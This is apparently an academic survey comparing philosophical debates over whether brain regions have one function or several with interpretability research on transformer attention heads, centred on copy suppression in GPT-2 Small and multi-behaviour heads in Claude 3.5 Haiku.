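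Burnston agrees with the holists that complexity refutes atomism. In the brain, a part's function can depend on outside events, the timing of its interactions, and the shape of the network around it. But he denies that decomposition needs atomism. It is enough that, within a given context, researchers can say what each part does and how that differs from what the others do.

He supports this with an experiment by Canolty and colleagues on the motor cortex of monkeys. The monkeys either reached for a target or moved a computer cursor by controlling the electrical activity at an electrode in their brains. The same cells took part in both tasks, but each cell's firing was linked to the background electrical rhythm differently during reaching and cursor control, and these patterns recurred reliably. The cells' contribution therefore changed with the task, but researchers could still say what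 they contributed to each.

Burnston claims only that complexity does not by itself make decomposition impossible, not that every system can be decomposed. He also notes that most of the studies he relies on are correlational.

### Having a function without performing it

Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, looks for a position between contextualism and invariantism. He borrows the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics. People still know their language when they misspeak or stay silent. Similarly, MT is still competent to signal motion when an animal looks at a motionless scene. On this view, MT has both of its functions all the time, and the context determines only which one it performs.

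The hardest case for Barack is the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in desire and fear. Reynolds and Berridge disrupted signalling there in rats, then put them in either a quiet, home-like place or a noisy one. At many sites in the middle of the region, the disruption led to eating and drinking in the quiet place but to fearful behaviour in the noisy one. It sounds contradictory to say that such a site always has both the function of producing desire and the function of producing dread, and the claim that it always produces one or the other is not very informative.

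Barack's solution is to separate the context a part is in now from the context in which it would perform the function. While a truck accelerates, its piston still has the function of compressing air during braking. Similarly, while a rat is in a noisy room, a site in its accumbens still has the function of producing desire in quiet rooms. A part can then have both functions permanently without conflict.

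Burnston had already objected to a version of this idea, because researchers want to know what MT contributes to a particular perception, and knowing everything it could do does not tell them that. Barack replies that explanations in neuroscience also generalise over many occasions, including occasions when a part fails, so they need functions that a part keeps when it isn't performing them. This is a good defence of general claims about MT, but anyone explaining a single response still has to cite the context. Once Barack has attached a context to each function, his description contains much the same information as Burnston's list.

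He also accepts that competence is not always permanent. If joining one network cut a region's connection to another, the region would lose any function that relied on that connection.

### Speaking only of what makes a difference

Klein went further in 2017 and proposed, as Mace reads him, that researchers stop assigning functions and report only causal roles. They would say that a change in a region makes a difference to some mental process, without adding that the region is *for* that process. A region can make a difference to any number of processes, so the question of whether it has one function or several no longer arises.

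Mace objects that functions are more than causal roles, and that anyone interested in functions has to ask what a region's activity is for. Neuroscientists also use assigned functions to guide their search for the mechanisms behind a task. And a list of differences alone gives no reason to treat the heart's pumping differently from its noise.

Someone could still adopt Klein's proposal as a rule about evidence, establishing what differences a region makes before arguing about its functions. Burnston considers the focus on difference-making compatible with contextualism.

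### How experimenters assign functions

The philosophical answers all assume that researchers can find out what a region does in at least one context. Mace examines how researchers try to do this for the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, and finds that many possible functions remain even when they consider only one context.

Her main example is an experiment from Tonegawa's laboratory. The researchers used optogenetics, a technique that genetically modifies chosen cells so that light can switch them on or off. They marked cells in the dentate gyrus that were active while mice explored a harmless place. Later, they switched these cells on while the mice received electric shocks somewhere else. When the mice returned to the harmless place, they froze in fear. The researchers concluded that the cells stored a memory of the place.

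Scientists have proposed more than seven functions for the dentate gyrus, and Mace finds that at least six of them fit this result. The cells might store the whole memory or only part of it. They might hold an index to a memory stored in the cortex, keep similar memories apart, or complete a memory from a fragment. Or they might modulate another structure that does one of these things. Some of these functions could coexist, but storing a memory and indexing one stored elsewhere are incompatible. The researchers settled on storage largely because earlier work had reported stored memories there.

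The experiment could not distinguish between them because the dentate gyrus is one step in a chain. Earlier steps have already processed its input, and later steps process its output before it affects whether the mouse freezes. To isolate its contribution, researchers would need to hold the activity of the other steps fixed, which they currently cannot do. Freezing is also a coarse measure, since many different memory faults could change it.

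Mace offers a partial remedy she calls subtractive analysis, in which researchers rule out proposed functions by testing two against each other, changing the experiment, or dividing the part being studied.

In 2017, Bernier and colleagues found that switching off the dentate gyrus in mice during training disrupted learning, but switching it off later did not stop them from recalling the place where they had received shocks. This suggested that the dentate gyrus helps mice acquire memories but not retrieve them. In a further experiment, some mice first explored a similar but harmless place. Switching off the dentate gyrus later made these mice freeze less in the dangerous place, and made mice without the earlier visit freeze more in the harmless one. Bernier and colleagues concluded that both groups were confusing the two places, so the dentate gyrus does help with retrieval, by telling similar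 places apart.

Another answer is to divide the component and assign each part its own function. In 2020, Sun and colleagues separated the memory cells of the dentate gyrus into two genetically distinct groups and found evidence that one helps mice generalise from a memory while the other helps them discriminate.

Subtractive analysis is only a partial remedy because it compares only functions that someone has already thought of. Earlier research and the experimenters' interests determine which functions are compared, and Mace admits that the choice is often arbitrary. She recommends that laboratories vary their experiments more, even if that means giving up the standard procedures that make results easy to compare. She leaves open whether current claims about function are warranted, though she sees many reasons for optimism.

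### From brains to neural networks

Researchers who write about neural networks have already borrowed ideas from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience. Rabiza's account of localisation follows a strategy that biologists have long used. Williams and colleagues hold that a network has no single correct decomposition, a view similar to one that philosophers of neuroscience hold about mechanisms in the brain. Barez and colleagues use a specificity score that falls when a component also affects other behaviours, which addresses a worry close to Poldrack's. These ideas help researchers divide a network into parts, but they do not settle whether each part keeps one function.

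Models differ from brains in ways that mostly make them easier to study. Mace's first difficulty, the lack of control over the rest of the circuit, largely disappears. When patching one attention head, a researcher can hold every other component at its values from an earlier run and repeat exactly the same prompt. Experiments on learning in mice can't be repeated this exactly, because a mouse can learn a particular fear for the first time only once. Control over a model still has limits, because it can give later layers unfamiliar inputs, as ablation can.

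Reverse inference is also easier to check in models than in brains. Neuroscientists estimate how often a region is active without a given process using data from whichever tasks experimenters happened to choose. Someone studying a model can run it on a large sample of the training distribution and count how often a component is active without the process.

Structure is less of a guide to function in models than in brains. Rathkopf could point to the distinctive anatomy of the hippocampus as a sign that it has a function of its own. A transformer's attention heads typically share the same design and differ in their learned weights.

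Those weights do not change from one prompt to the next, so an attention head always applies the same operation to its input. Invariantists have no such fixed operation to point to for most brain regions. The context can alter a head's effect only by changing what reaches the head or what later layers do with its output. Barack describes a case of the second kind in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where the same neurons signal a location either for moving the eyes or for shifting attention, depending on the rest of the network. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further, can however change the weights and so the head's competence.

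Bergeron's answer is more promising for attention heads than for MT, because the weights specify exactly how a head works, even though its uses can vary. But a version of Burnston's objection still applies. The general formula for attention is true of every head, so it can't tell one head from another. The full weight matrices can, but they are far too long to explain anything.

Exact control doesn't remove Mace's other difficulty either, which is that researchers have to think of the candidate functions. Thousands of prompts with repeated names can't distinguish "copies names" from "copies any repeated word", just as more pictures of golden retrievers couldn't show that a detector responds to floppy ears.

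## Copy suppression, a single function for one head

The strongest case for a single function is an attention head in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and this one is called head 10.7 because it is head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero. Studies of different tasks had described it differently. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) proposed one description to cover them: if earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, the head lowers that token's score.

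### A head that favoured the wrong answer

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is "Mary". The model scores the right name above the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. Three "name mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them "negative name mover heads" and speculated that they help the model hedge, reducing its loss when it makes mistakes.

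Olsson and colleagues had found something similar in 2022 using repeated sequences of tokens. Induction heads raise the score of the token that would continue such a sequence, while "anti-induction heads" lower it.

Head 10.7 looks helpful on another task. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the model can either repeat "Google" or recall "Apple". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for about 70% of the total effect against the false answer, so the study described them as supporting factual recall.

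These descriptions are compatible because in each task the head suppresses a token that other components have copied from the prompt. This works against the right answer in the story about Mary, where the copied token is correct, and favors it in the prompt about the iPhone, where the copied token is wrong.

### How the head works

After "All's fair in love and", the next word should be "war". According to McDougall and colleagues, GPT-2 Small gets there in three steps:

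1. Earlier layers predict "love", because it has already occurred in the sentence.
2. At the word "and", head 10.7 picks up this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the score of "love", which leaves "war" as the most likely word.

*All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the project, reports that the model predicts "love and love" when the head is removed.

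Lowering the probability of copied tokens can improve predictions overall because confident mistakes add a large loss. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose earlier layers give a copied token a probability of 90%, and the head lowers its logit by 1, which reduces the probability to about 77%. The loss rises by 0.16 if the copied token is right, and falls by 0.84 if it is wrong, because every other token becomes 2.3 times as probable. The head helps on average if the copied token is wrong more than 16% of the time. In a task where the copied token is always right, the same head always raises the loss.

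Measurements of the model's confidence fit this explanation. Most heads make GPT-2 Small more overconfident, but head 10.7 and two other negative heads make it less so.

### Evidence from the weights and from broad text

In the peer-reviewed version of *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) first examined the head's weights, without running the model on any text. For each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, they used the OV circuit to calculate what the head would write if it attended only to that token. In 84.7% of cases, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose scores fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

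To test the QK circuit, the researchers gave the head a query representing a confident prediction of one token and checked which token it would attend to most. It was the predicted token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so the head might just have been matching similar vectors. But the match was much weaker when the query represented the current token instead, which counts against that explanation.

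Weights show what a head would do in idealised conditions. To see what it does on real text, McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They took the 5% of predictions on which removing the head did the most damage, which account for half of its benefit to the model. In a sample of these, 80% were copy suppression by three tests:

- A token from earlier in the text was among the model's ten most confident predictions before the head acted.
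- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most.

In one example, a text described "Adobe users" who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe", and the head made a third "Adobe" less likely, which helped the model predict "passwords". This test covers many kinds of text, but it selects cases where the head is useful, so it provides little evidence about the head's other effects.

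### What the 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour the description covers by removing everything else the head does. Their "copy suppression-preserving ablation" keeps the head's output from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model currently predicts most strongly, and replaces its output from the rest with an average. For each token it keeps, the ablation preserves only the head's effect of lowering that token's own score.

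They then compared the model's predictions with and without these restrictions, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical. As a baseline, they replaced the whole of the head's direct contribution to the output with an average. The share of the effect explained is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{restricted}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

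where each $\overline{D}$ is the average divergence from the normal predictions over OpenWebText. If removing the head's contribution gave an average divergence of 0.100 and restricting it gave 0.0231, the share would be 76.9%, which is the result they obtained. The restriction on what the head writes costs more than the restriction on where it gets its information. Applied alone, they leave 81.1% and 95.2% of the effect.

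The 76.9% figure is an average dominated by predictions that the head changes a lot, so it does not mean that the head performs copy suppression 76.9% of the time. The description does better where the head has a larger effect, explaining 88.1% of that effect in the 1% of cases where removing the head changes the predictions most.

Head 10.7's score of 76.9% was the highest, but the same restrictions preserved over half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. A head can therefore score 50% without being a copy suppressor.

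How much of the head's effect copy suppression explains also depends on the measure. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that were already improbable, even when the right answer is one of them. McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation using the loss. Copy suppression explained 82% of the head's effect when they let improvements and harms cancel out, but only 45% when they counted the size of every change regardless of direction.

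Cancelling between helpful and harmful effects makes a large difference here because head 10.7 worsens almost as many predictions as it improves. This mix is compatible with a single function, since suppressing a copied token does harm whenever copying it would have been right. It is also common among heads in the last three layers, most of which have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions.

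### When and how strongly the head acts

The restricted head keeps its attention weights from the normal run, so the 76.9% doesn't show that the description is enough to predict how strongly the head will act on a new text. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain this precisely.

In the simplest version of the researchers' account, the head's attention to a token should depend on how strongly earlier layers predict that token. When they recalculated the attention from this information alone, they recovered only 25% of the head's effect. They then counted related tokens as well and fitted two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary, which raised the share recovered to 61% with no restriction on what the head writes.

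The head's attention also depends on some other information, which the researchers could not identify. *All's Fair in Love and Love* calls this the main limitation of the work. For a long time the researchers firmly believed that the prediction itself was the main input, because they had run only experiments that seemed to support this.

### Noise, a second function or an imprecise description

The model does the same calculation every time it receives the same text, so the unexplained effects can't be random error in the usual sense. They could still be small side effects with no pattern worth describing, and the results based on the loss give this some support. When the researchers counted every change, the description explained 45% of the head's effect overall but 73.3% in the 1% of cases with the largest changes.

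Some of the remainder comes from an imprecise description. The head often lowers a close relative of the attended token more than the token itself. For example, it lowers "prison" after attending to "prisons". McDougall and colleagues looked at the cases where the attended token was among the ten most lowered but not first. In 90% of them, the most lowered token was a variant such as a plural, a capitalised form or another word with the same root. They suggest the name "semantic copy suppression". This revision is useful because it lets us predict which other tokens the head will lower.

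The evidence on a second function is mixed. McDougall and colleagues write that the 61% result "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions". Yet when they examined the 57 worst failures out of 6,000 cases, the head was attending most to a capitalised word in 39 of them. They concluded that their calculation had probably missed instances of copy suppression, not that the head was doing something else. They also found that the unexplained part of the head's input tends to matter on the same prompts as the explained part. It rarely mattered alone, as it often should have if the head sometimes attended to a token for an unrelated reason.

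An imprecise description is therefore the best explanation of the largest failures, but the way the researchers refined their test weakens the case against a second function. *All's Fair in Love and Love* describes how they repeatedly looked for cases that the ablation failed to capture "even though the behaviour clearly looks like copy suppression", and adjusted the ablation to include them. This works well for finding missed instances of a known function, but it is a poor way to find a new one because it passes over every failure that doesn't look like copy suppression.

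Copy suppression still avoids the objection that a single function must be too general to be informative, because it can be used to predict which token's score will fall. The claim is only that this is the head's main role. The 2023 abstract describes "one main role across the entire training distribution", while the 2024 version places more emphasis on copy suppression as a "motif" that recurs in different heads.

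### Self-repair

Copy suppression also helps explain why ablation can give misleading results. If researchers remove the name mover heads in the task with Mary and John, earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 suppresses it less, which makes up for some of the damage. This is an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablation.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component's contribution to the right answer changed when they removed the three name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total compensation. Much of the rest came from "backup" heads, which Wang and colleagues had discovered. The name movers' output normally keeps these heads from attending to "Mary", and without it they attend to the name and copy it.

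Head 10.7 therefore has a different effect in the damaged model, although it still follows the same rule. The two negative heads also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 lowers a token's logit, head 11.10 lowers it less, so removing head 10.7 increases the suppression from head 11.10.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair across a broad range of text in several families of models. They compared a head's direct effect, which is the amount it adds directly to the correct token's logit, with how far that logit falls when they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for about 0.3.

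They found self-repair in many heads, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with a sizeable direct effect, they saw no clear relation between that effect and the result of removing the head.

Some of this compensation happens without other heads. Before the model calculates its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division makes the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. They trace another part to a few neurons, different ones on different prompts, that normally cancel some of what earlier components write.

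An ablation effect that varies across prompts is weak evidence that a head has several functions, because the variation may come from the rest of the model. Measuring only the direct effect avoids much of this problem but misses anything the head contributes through later layers. This omission is minor for head 10.7. Removing its direct contribution raised the average loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03, while removing its indirect contributions raised it by 0.0016.

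### Later tests

In the closest thing to an independent test, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined whether heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress false statements in particular or copied tokens in general. With false statements in the prompt, multiplying the heads' attention to the copied token by ten raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. The researchers then replaced the false statements with true ones. If the heads suppressed only false statements, strengthening them should have made little difference, but the share of true answers fell below 70%. This supports copy suppression over the narrower description of the heads as supporters of factual recall.

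The same study found that the strength of the heads' effect depends on the kind of answer, such as a location or a language. In GPT-2 Small, the most influential heads had an effect in the same direction for every kind of answer, but some heads in Pythia-6.9B, a much larger model, changed direction. One favoured the copied answer for locations and the factual answer for languages, so its average effect was close to zero despite large effects on individual prompts.

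Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, also found that strengthening heads 10.7 and 11.10 did little for subjects that were rare in the original set of prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, individual heads were much less specialised, and the push towards factual answers was spread over more heads.

McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in several families of models, including Pythia models with over 6 billion parameters, but those in Llama-2 were weaker. *All's Fair in Love and Love* reports that no other head they examined was as clean as head 10.7. So the strong case that head 10.7 has a single function doesn't show that most heads have one.

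More recent studies have found other heads that lower particular answers. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes one in Gemma 3-12B that helps lower the original answer when the prompt negates a statement. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes "cancellers", which work against the right answer when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. These heads resemble head 10.7 in lowering an answer, but that is only the last step of copy suppression, which also requires the head to be responding to an earlier prediction of that answer.

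### Why such heads form

McDougall and colleagues did not know why training produces copy-suppressing heads. They suggested that the heads might reduce overconfidence, correct naive copying by earlier layers, or offset a side effect of using the same matrix for input and output. The last explanation cannot account for negative heads in models that use separate matrices. On the selected-effect account, a part's function is what training selected it for, so the head's function depends on why training produced it.

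If the heads form to correct copying, copying should develop first or at the same time. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested the order in three Pythia models, using the same kind of sentence about two names. Early in training, the models came to prefer the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. In the smallest model, accuracy fell to 32%, well below chance, even as its general predictions improved. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, while the head that would later suppress it gave that name less than 1% of its attention. A thousand training steps later, that head gave the name 85% of its attention.

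When Dahiya and Blondin put the fully trained version of this head into the early model, the model began to favor the right name. Depending on model size, this closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and fully trained models in how strongly they favor that name. The result fits the idea that suppression develops in response to copying, but the order in which the two develop isn't enough to establish it. Dahiya and Blondin note that the training data might produce the same order for other reasons.

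Copy suppression may have a different origin in the small list-sorting model studied in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025). The suppressing head runs in parallel with the copying head and doesn't receive its output, so it can't be detecting and correcting that head's mistakes. It seems to make fine adjustments to the copying head's contribution, which slightly lowers the loss.

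## Heads surveyed on broad text

Copy suppression remained the main role of head 10.7 when researchers moved from one task to ordinary text. They have to examine other heads on all kinds of text, without choosing a task first, to learn how typical this is. Most of the heads they have examined this way seem to do several things, though a few seem to do one thing that is broader than their names suggest.

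### Sorting one head's attention patterns

In 2023, researchers surveyed head 1.4 of a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLP blocks. They already knew that, within a single prompt, the head attended to roughly the previous token at some positions and acted as an induction head at others.

The researchers ran the model on 5,000 random prompts from its training data, which consists of web text and code. At every position, a head divides its attention among the tokens so far, and they collected about five million of these divisions. They sorted each one into a simple category if that category accounted for at least 95% of the attention. Most often, the head attended to the last few tokens. In the next largest group, the head was inactive, meaning it attended to special tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

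Many positions fitted none of the categories, including about 87% of those at two kinds of indented new line. The head's attention at these positions could still follow a pattern. From one indented line of code, for example, it often attended to another line with a deeper indent, but the researchers had no category for this. The survey therefore shows that the head has more than two attention patterns, but not how many.

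A head can attend to something that the model doesn't use. The researchers therefore wrote prompts that brought out three of the patterns and, at the position that mattered, redirected the head's attention to the start of the text.

| Pattern | Prompts | Right token ranked first: normal | Right token ranked first: redirected | Average probability of right token: normal | Average probability of right token: redirected |
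|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Attending to a deeper indent | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Attending to the previous token | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Redirecting the head's attention at other positions made little difference, so the model relies on all three patterns. Because the researchers wrote the prompts for this purpose, the figures don't show how often the model relies on these patterns in ordinary text.

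The experiment also doesn't establish what the head passes on. A head that attends to three kinds of position could still perform a single operation on the information at all of them. The researchers made little progress in explaining how this head produces its patterns.

### Successor heads

Successor heads are named for the task of moving to the next item in a series, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from "2" to "3". They occur in several families of models, ranging from 31 million to at least 12 billion parameters. Across these models, they rely on similar features that represent a number's remainder after division by ten, so 3, 13 and 23 share a feature.

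Researchers found that, on broad text, a successor head also completed acronyms, copied earlier tokens, and helped to predict a number larger than an earlier one, such as the year a war ended. Predicting a larger number is arguably close to succession, since later years follow earlier ones. Forming an acronym from the initials of a phrase is harder to explain as moving to the next item.

A test designed around a head's original task can easily miss its other behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a search for successor heads in an 18-layer model. Researchers passed numbers, letters, days and months through each head's OV circuit and compared the scores the head gave to other items of these kinds. The best head gave its highest score to the next item about 80% of the time, and the second-best about 60%. A head that also completes acronyms could have got the same result,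 because the test contains no phrases to abbreviate.

The researchers then ran the model on complete series and ablated each head in turn. The three heads that had scored highest in the weight-based test ranked first, third and fifth for their effect on the right answer. The heads ranked second and fourth were in earlier layers and may prepare information that the successor heads use. A faster method of estimating each head's contribution gave the same top head but otherwise matched the other methods poorly.

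This is good evidence that the top heads perform succession and that the model uses them for it, but not that they do nothing else. Anthropic did not establish which contexts the heads work in, such as numbered lists, years or ordinary prose.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) cites the varied behaviour of successor heads as part of a wider criticism of naming heads after tasks. This practice produces something like a dictionary of separate entries, which doesn't show how one kind of head relates to another.

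### Every head in GPT-2 Small

In 2024, researchers inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the layer's twelve heads. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature's direction therefore has twelve segments, one per head, and the length of a segment roughly measures how strongly that head writes the feature.

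For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the longest segments. An annotator looked at the texts in which these features were active and judged whether they had something in common.

| Judgement | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| None of these | 118 | 81.9% |

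The researchers concluded that over 90% of the heads perform more than one task. That figure includes every head outside the first row (130 of 144), even the eight with only one or two stray features. If we count those eight as having a single role, the share with more than one role falls to 85%.

Even a random sample of ten features would miss a second role behind one in ten of a head's features about 35% of the time. The features examined were the top ten, where a head's most prominent role may crowd out the others. The researchers therefore treat ten related features as only weak evidence of a single role. This limitation would make the 90% too low, but other errors could make it too high. The autoencoder may have learned some spurious features, or the annotator may have missed a more abstract pattern that connects the features.

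The count depended directly on how abstract a pattern the researchers accepted. All ten features of head 8.1 involve copying a preposition, such as "with", "from" or "for", and the researchers listed it as a candidate for a single role. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the subject of a text and raise words that suit it. The researchers listed this head as having several roles because some of the subjects were unrelated, but admitted that it could plausibly be a general "context" head. One description covers all ten features of each head, so the researchers had to judge relatedness to classify the two heads differently.

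The top features of head 10.2 included copying whole numbers and completing web addresses, so the researchers also wrote prompts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10. Removing head 10.2 raised the loss on both tasks clearly more than removing the others did. This confirms that the head contributes to both tasks, but not that it uses a different operation for each.

Some heads that take part in the task with Mary and John had no top features that reflected their role in it. The researchers thought this was probably because the task is not these heads' main function.

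### Tests for counting a head's functions

The most detailed survey so far is of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that shows the texts on which a head attends most strongly, and several ways to analyse what it does there. They applied it to a handful of heads, including two that earlier studies had named after a narrow task. Because they did not choose the heads at random, the results can't show what share of heads have several functions. But in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) have since made the same displays available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, so other researchers can look for similar cases.

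One test is to see whether the head's internal activity forms separate clusters, which would suggest separate behaviours. When a head attends from one token to another, it computes a query vector (Q) from the first and a key vector (K) from the second, and writes an output (O). Luger and colleagues collected these vectors for the pairs of tokens with the largest outputs. They plotted them using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

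Two behaviours may look separate in a PCA plot because of differences that have no effect on attention, or look mixed because they differ only in dimensions that the plot leaves out. A head with one function can also produce clusters. For example, the outputs of a head that copies names and dates might form two clusters simply because names and dates have different vectors. Luger and colleagues therefore use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not to test them.

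Feature attribution breaks the head's work down further. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, express the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. The head's attention score, before the softmax turns scores into shares of attention, then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\left(f_i^\top W_{QK}\,f_j\right)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

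Here $x_q$ is the stream at the position that attends, and $x_k$ is the stream at the position it attends to. The $f$s are feature directions, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of those features at the two positions, and $W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$. If two features have strengths of 2 and 3 and the factor in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Researchers list the largest terms to see why the head attended where it did. Applying the same approach to the OV circuit shows which features the head reads at the attended token and which it writes.

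Attribution explains the score for one pair of tokens, but the attention a token receives also depends on the scores of other tokens. With one competing token, a token that scores 3 receives 95% of the attention if the other scores 0, but only half if the other also scores 3. A head could therefore follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B", and examining one pair of tokens at a time would miss it. The error terms can also hide part of the explanation, and an attribution applies only to the text it was computed on.

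The number of important feature pairs also does not equal the number of functions. Kamath and colleagues gave the model a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary". Two independent pairs of features helped it continue with "Sue". One matched "Mary" with the token after an earlier "Mary", and the other matched features for the names of aunts and uncles. Both had the same function, which was to repeat a name.

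The term in brackets, $f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j$, is a virtual weight. It depends only on the features and the head's weights, so researchers can calculate it even for features that never occur together in a text. Luger and colleagues use a related comparison. They pass features through the head's key weights, and separately through its query weights, and check which ones end up close together, since those have similar effects on where the head attends.

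This test can also mislead, because a head's keys have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so some unrelated features will end up close together by accident. A list of neighbours is informative only if the neighbours have something in common, which again a person has to judge.

A newer method may help with one of PCA's problems. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space shared by queries and keys into small, interpretable parts. Attention scores are high when query and key features line up within these parts, so the method is tied more closely to attention than a plot of overall variation is. However, it covers only the QK side of a head, and the "Aunt Mary" example suggests that several parts could still serve one function.

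### The line-width head

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model tracks the number of characters, and attention heads use this count to estimate how much room is left. One head in an early layer attends from each newline to the previous one and helps compute the width of the line.

On broad text, Luger and colleagues saw the same head do two other things. The model's tokenizer splits the years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends between the parts of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These two behaviours and the original one account for most of the examples the researchers looked at.

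The three behaviours formed distinct clusters in the queries, keys and outputs. The points had been labelled by simple rules about the tokens, without using the PCA, so the agreement between labels and clusters is evidence that the behaviours are distinct. The researchers are fairly confident that the head has several unrelated behaviours.

The head's behaviours on lines, years and words all fit a single function, which is attending to the start of the current unit. We can also use this description to predict new behaviours. But the features closest to a feature for years, after passing through the head's weights, were all about years. If the head applied one general rule, we would expect features for lines or words among them.

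Another result counts against the general rule. When the researchers tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The tokenizer splits 1987 to 1999 in the same way as those earlier years, so a head that attended to the start of any unit should have treated them all alike. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit. Researchers who have found and named a behaviour may still not be able to predict from the name exactly when it occurs.

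Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test but have not carried it out. The test is to find weights for three separate heads, each with one of the behaviours, and show that the three together reproduce the original head.

They also point out that heads can have several functions for a different reason than neurons do. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need the output of other neurons to distinguish them. A head can write in many directions. It could write information about years in one direction and about line width in another, and later layers could distinguish the two from this head's output alone. So a head can be polysemantic without superposition, though the researchers don't know whether this one is. A single behaviour may also be spread over several heads, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports for some attention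 behaviours.

### The answer-selection head

The head that looked most specialised had the broadest description. Kamath and colleagues had found it among a small group of heads while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers multiple-choice questions. When the model reads the options, a "correct answer" feature activates on the right one. When the model is about to answer, these heads attend to the option with that feature and copy its label, such as "B". The researchers tested this account by weakening the feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one.

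Even then there were signs that the heads did not work only on multiple choice. A constant part of the query, present in any text, already favoured correct answers, and features specific to multiple choice strengthened that effect. Kamath and colleagues also warned that their labels described only what the heads did on the prompts they studied, and they generally expected the heads to have other roles on broader text.

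Luger and colleagues looked at the texts on which one of these heads attended most strongly, and none of the top examples was a multiple-choice question. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing, which they say is typical of heads in the middle layers. The PCA was no more help, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed a continuous cloud.

Attribution was more informative. In every example the researchers examined, the OV circuit copied content from the attended token. The QK circuit matched a key feature that marked content as relevant with a query feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content. In a multiple-choice question, the relevant content was the right answer. Other examples came from sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers. The researchers suggest that the head helps the model repeat earlier content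 by identifying what the model is about to mention.

### One behaviour or many that share a template

These examples have a similar structure, but each involves different features. The query feature for multiple choice, for instance, never occurs together with the key feature for sentiment. Luger and colleagues ask whether the head has one behaviour or many behaviours that share a template.

The difference is easiest to see in combinations that are missing from ordinary text. The table shows, in simplified form, the attention scores each possibility predicts.

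| Query: the model is about to give | Key: the token is marked as | If there is one behaviour | If there are two behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A multiple-choice answer | The correct answer | High | High |
| A multiple-choice answer | The right sentiment | High | Low |
| A sentiment | The correct answer | High | Low |
| A sentiment | The right sentiment | High | High |

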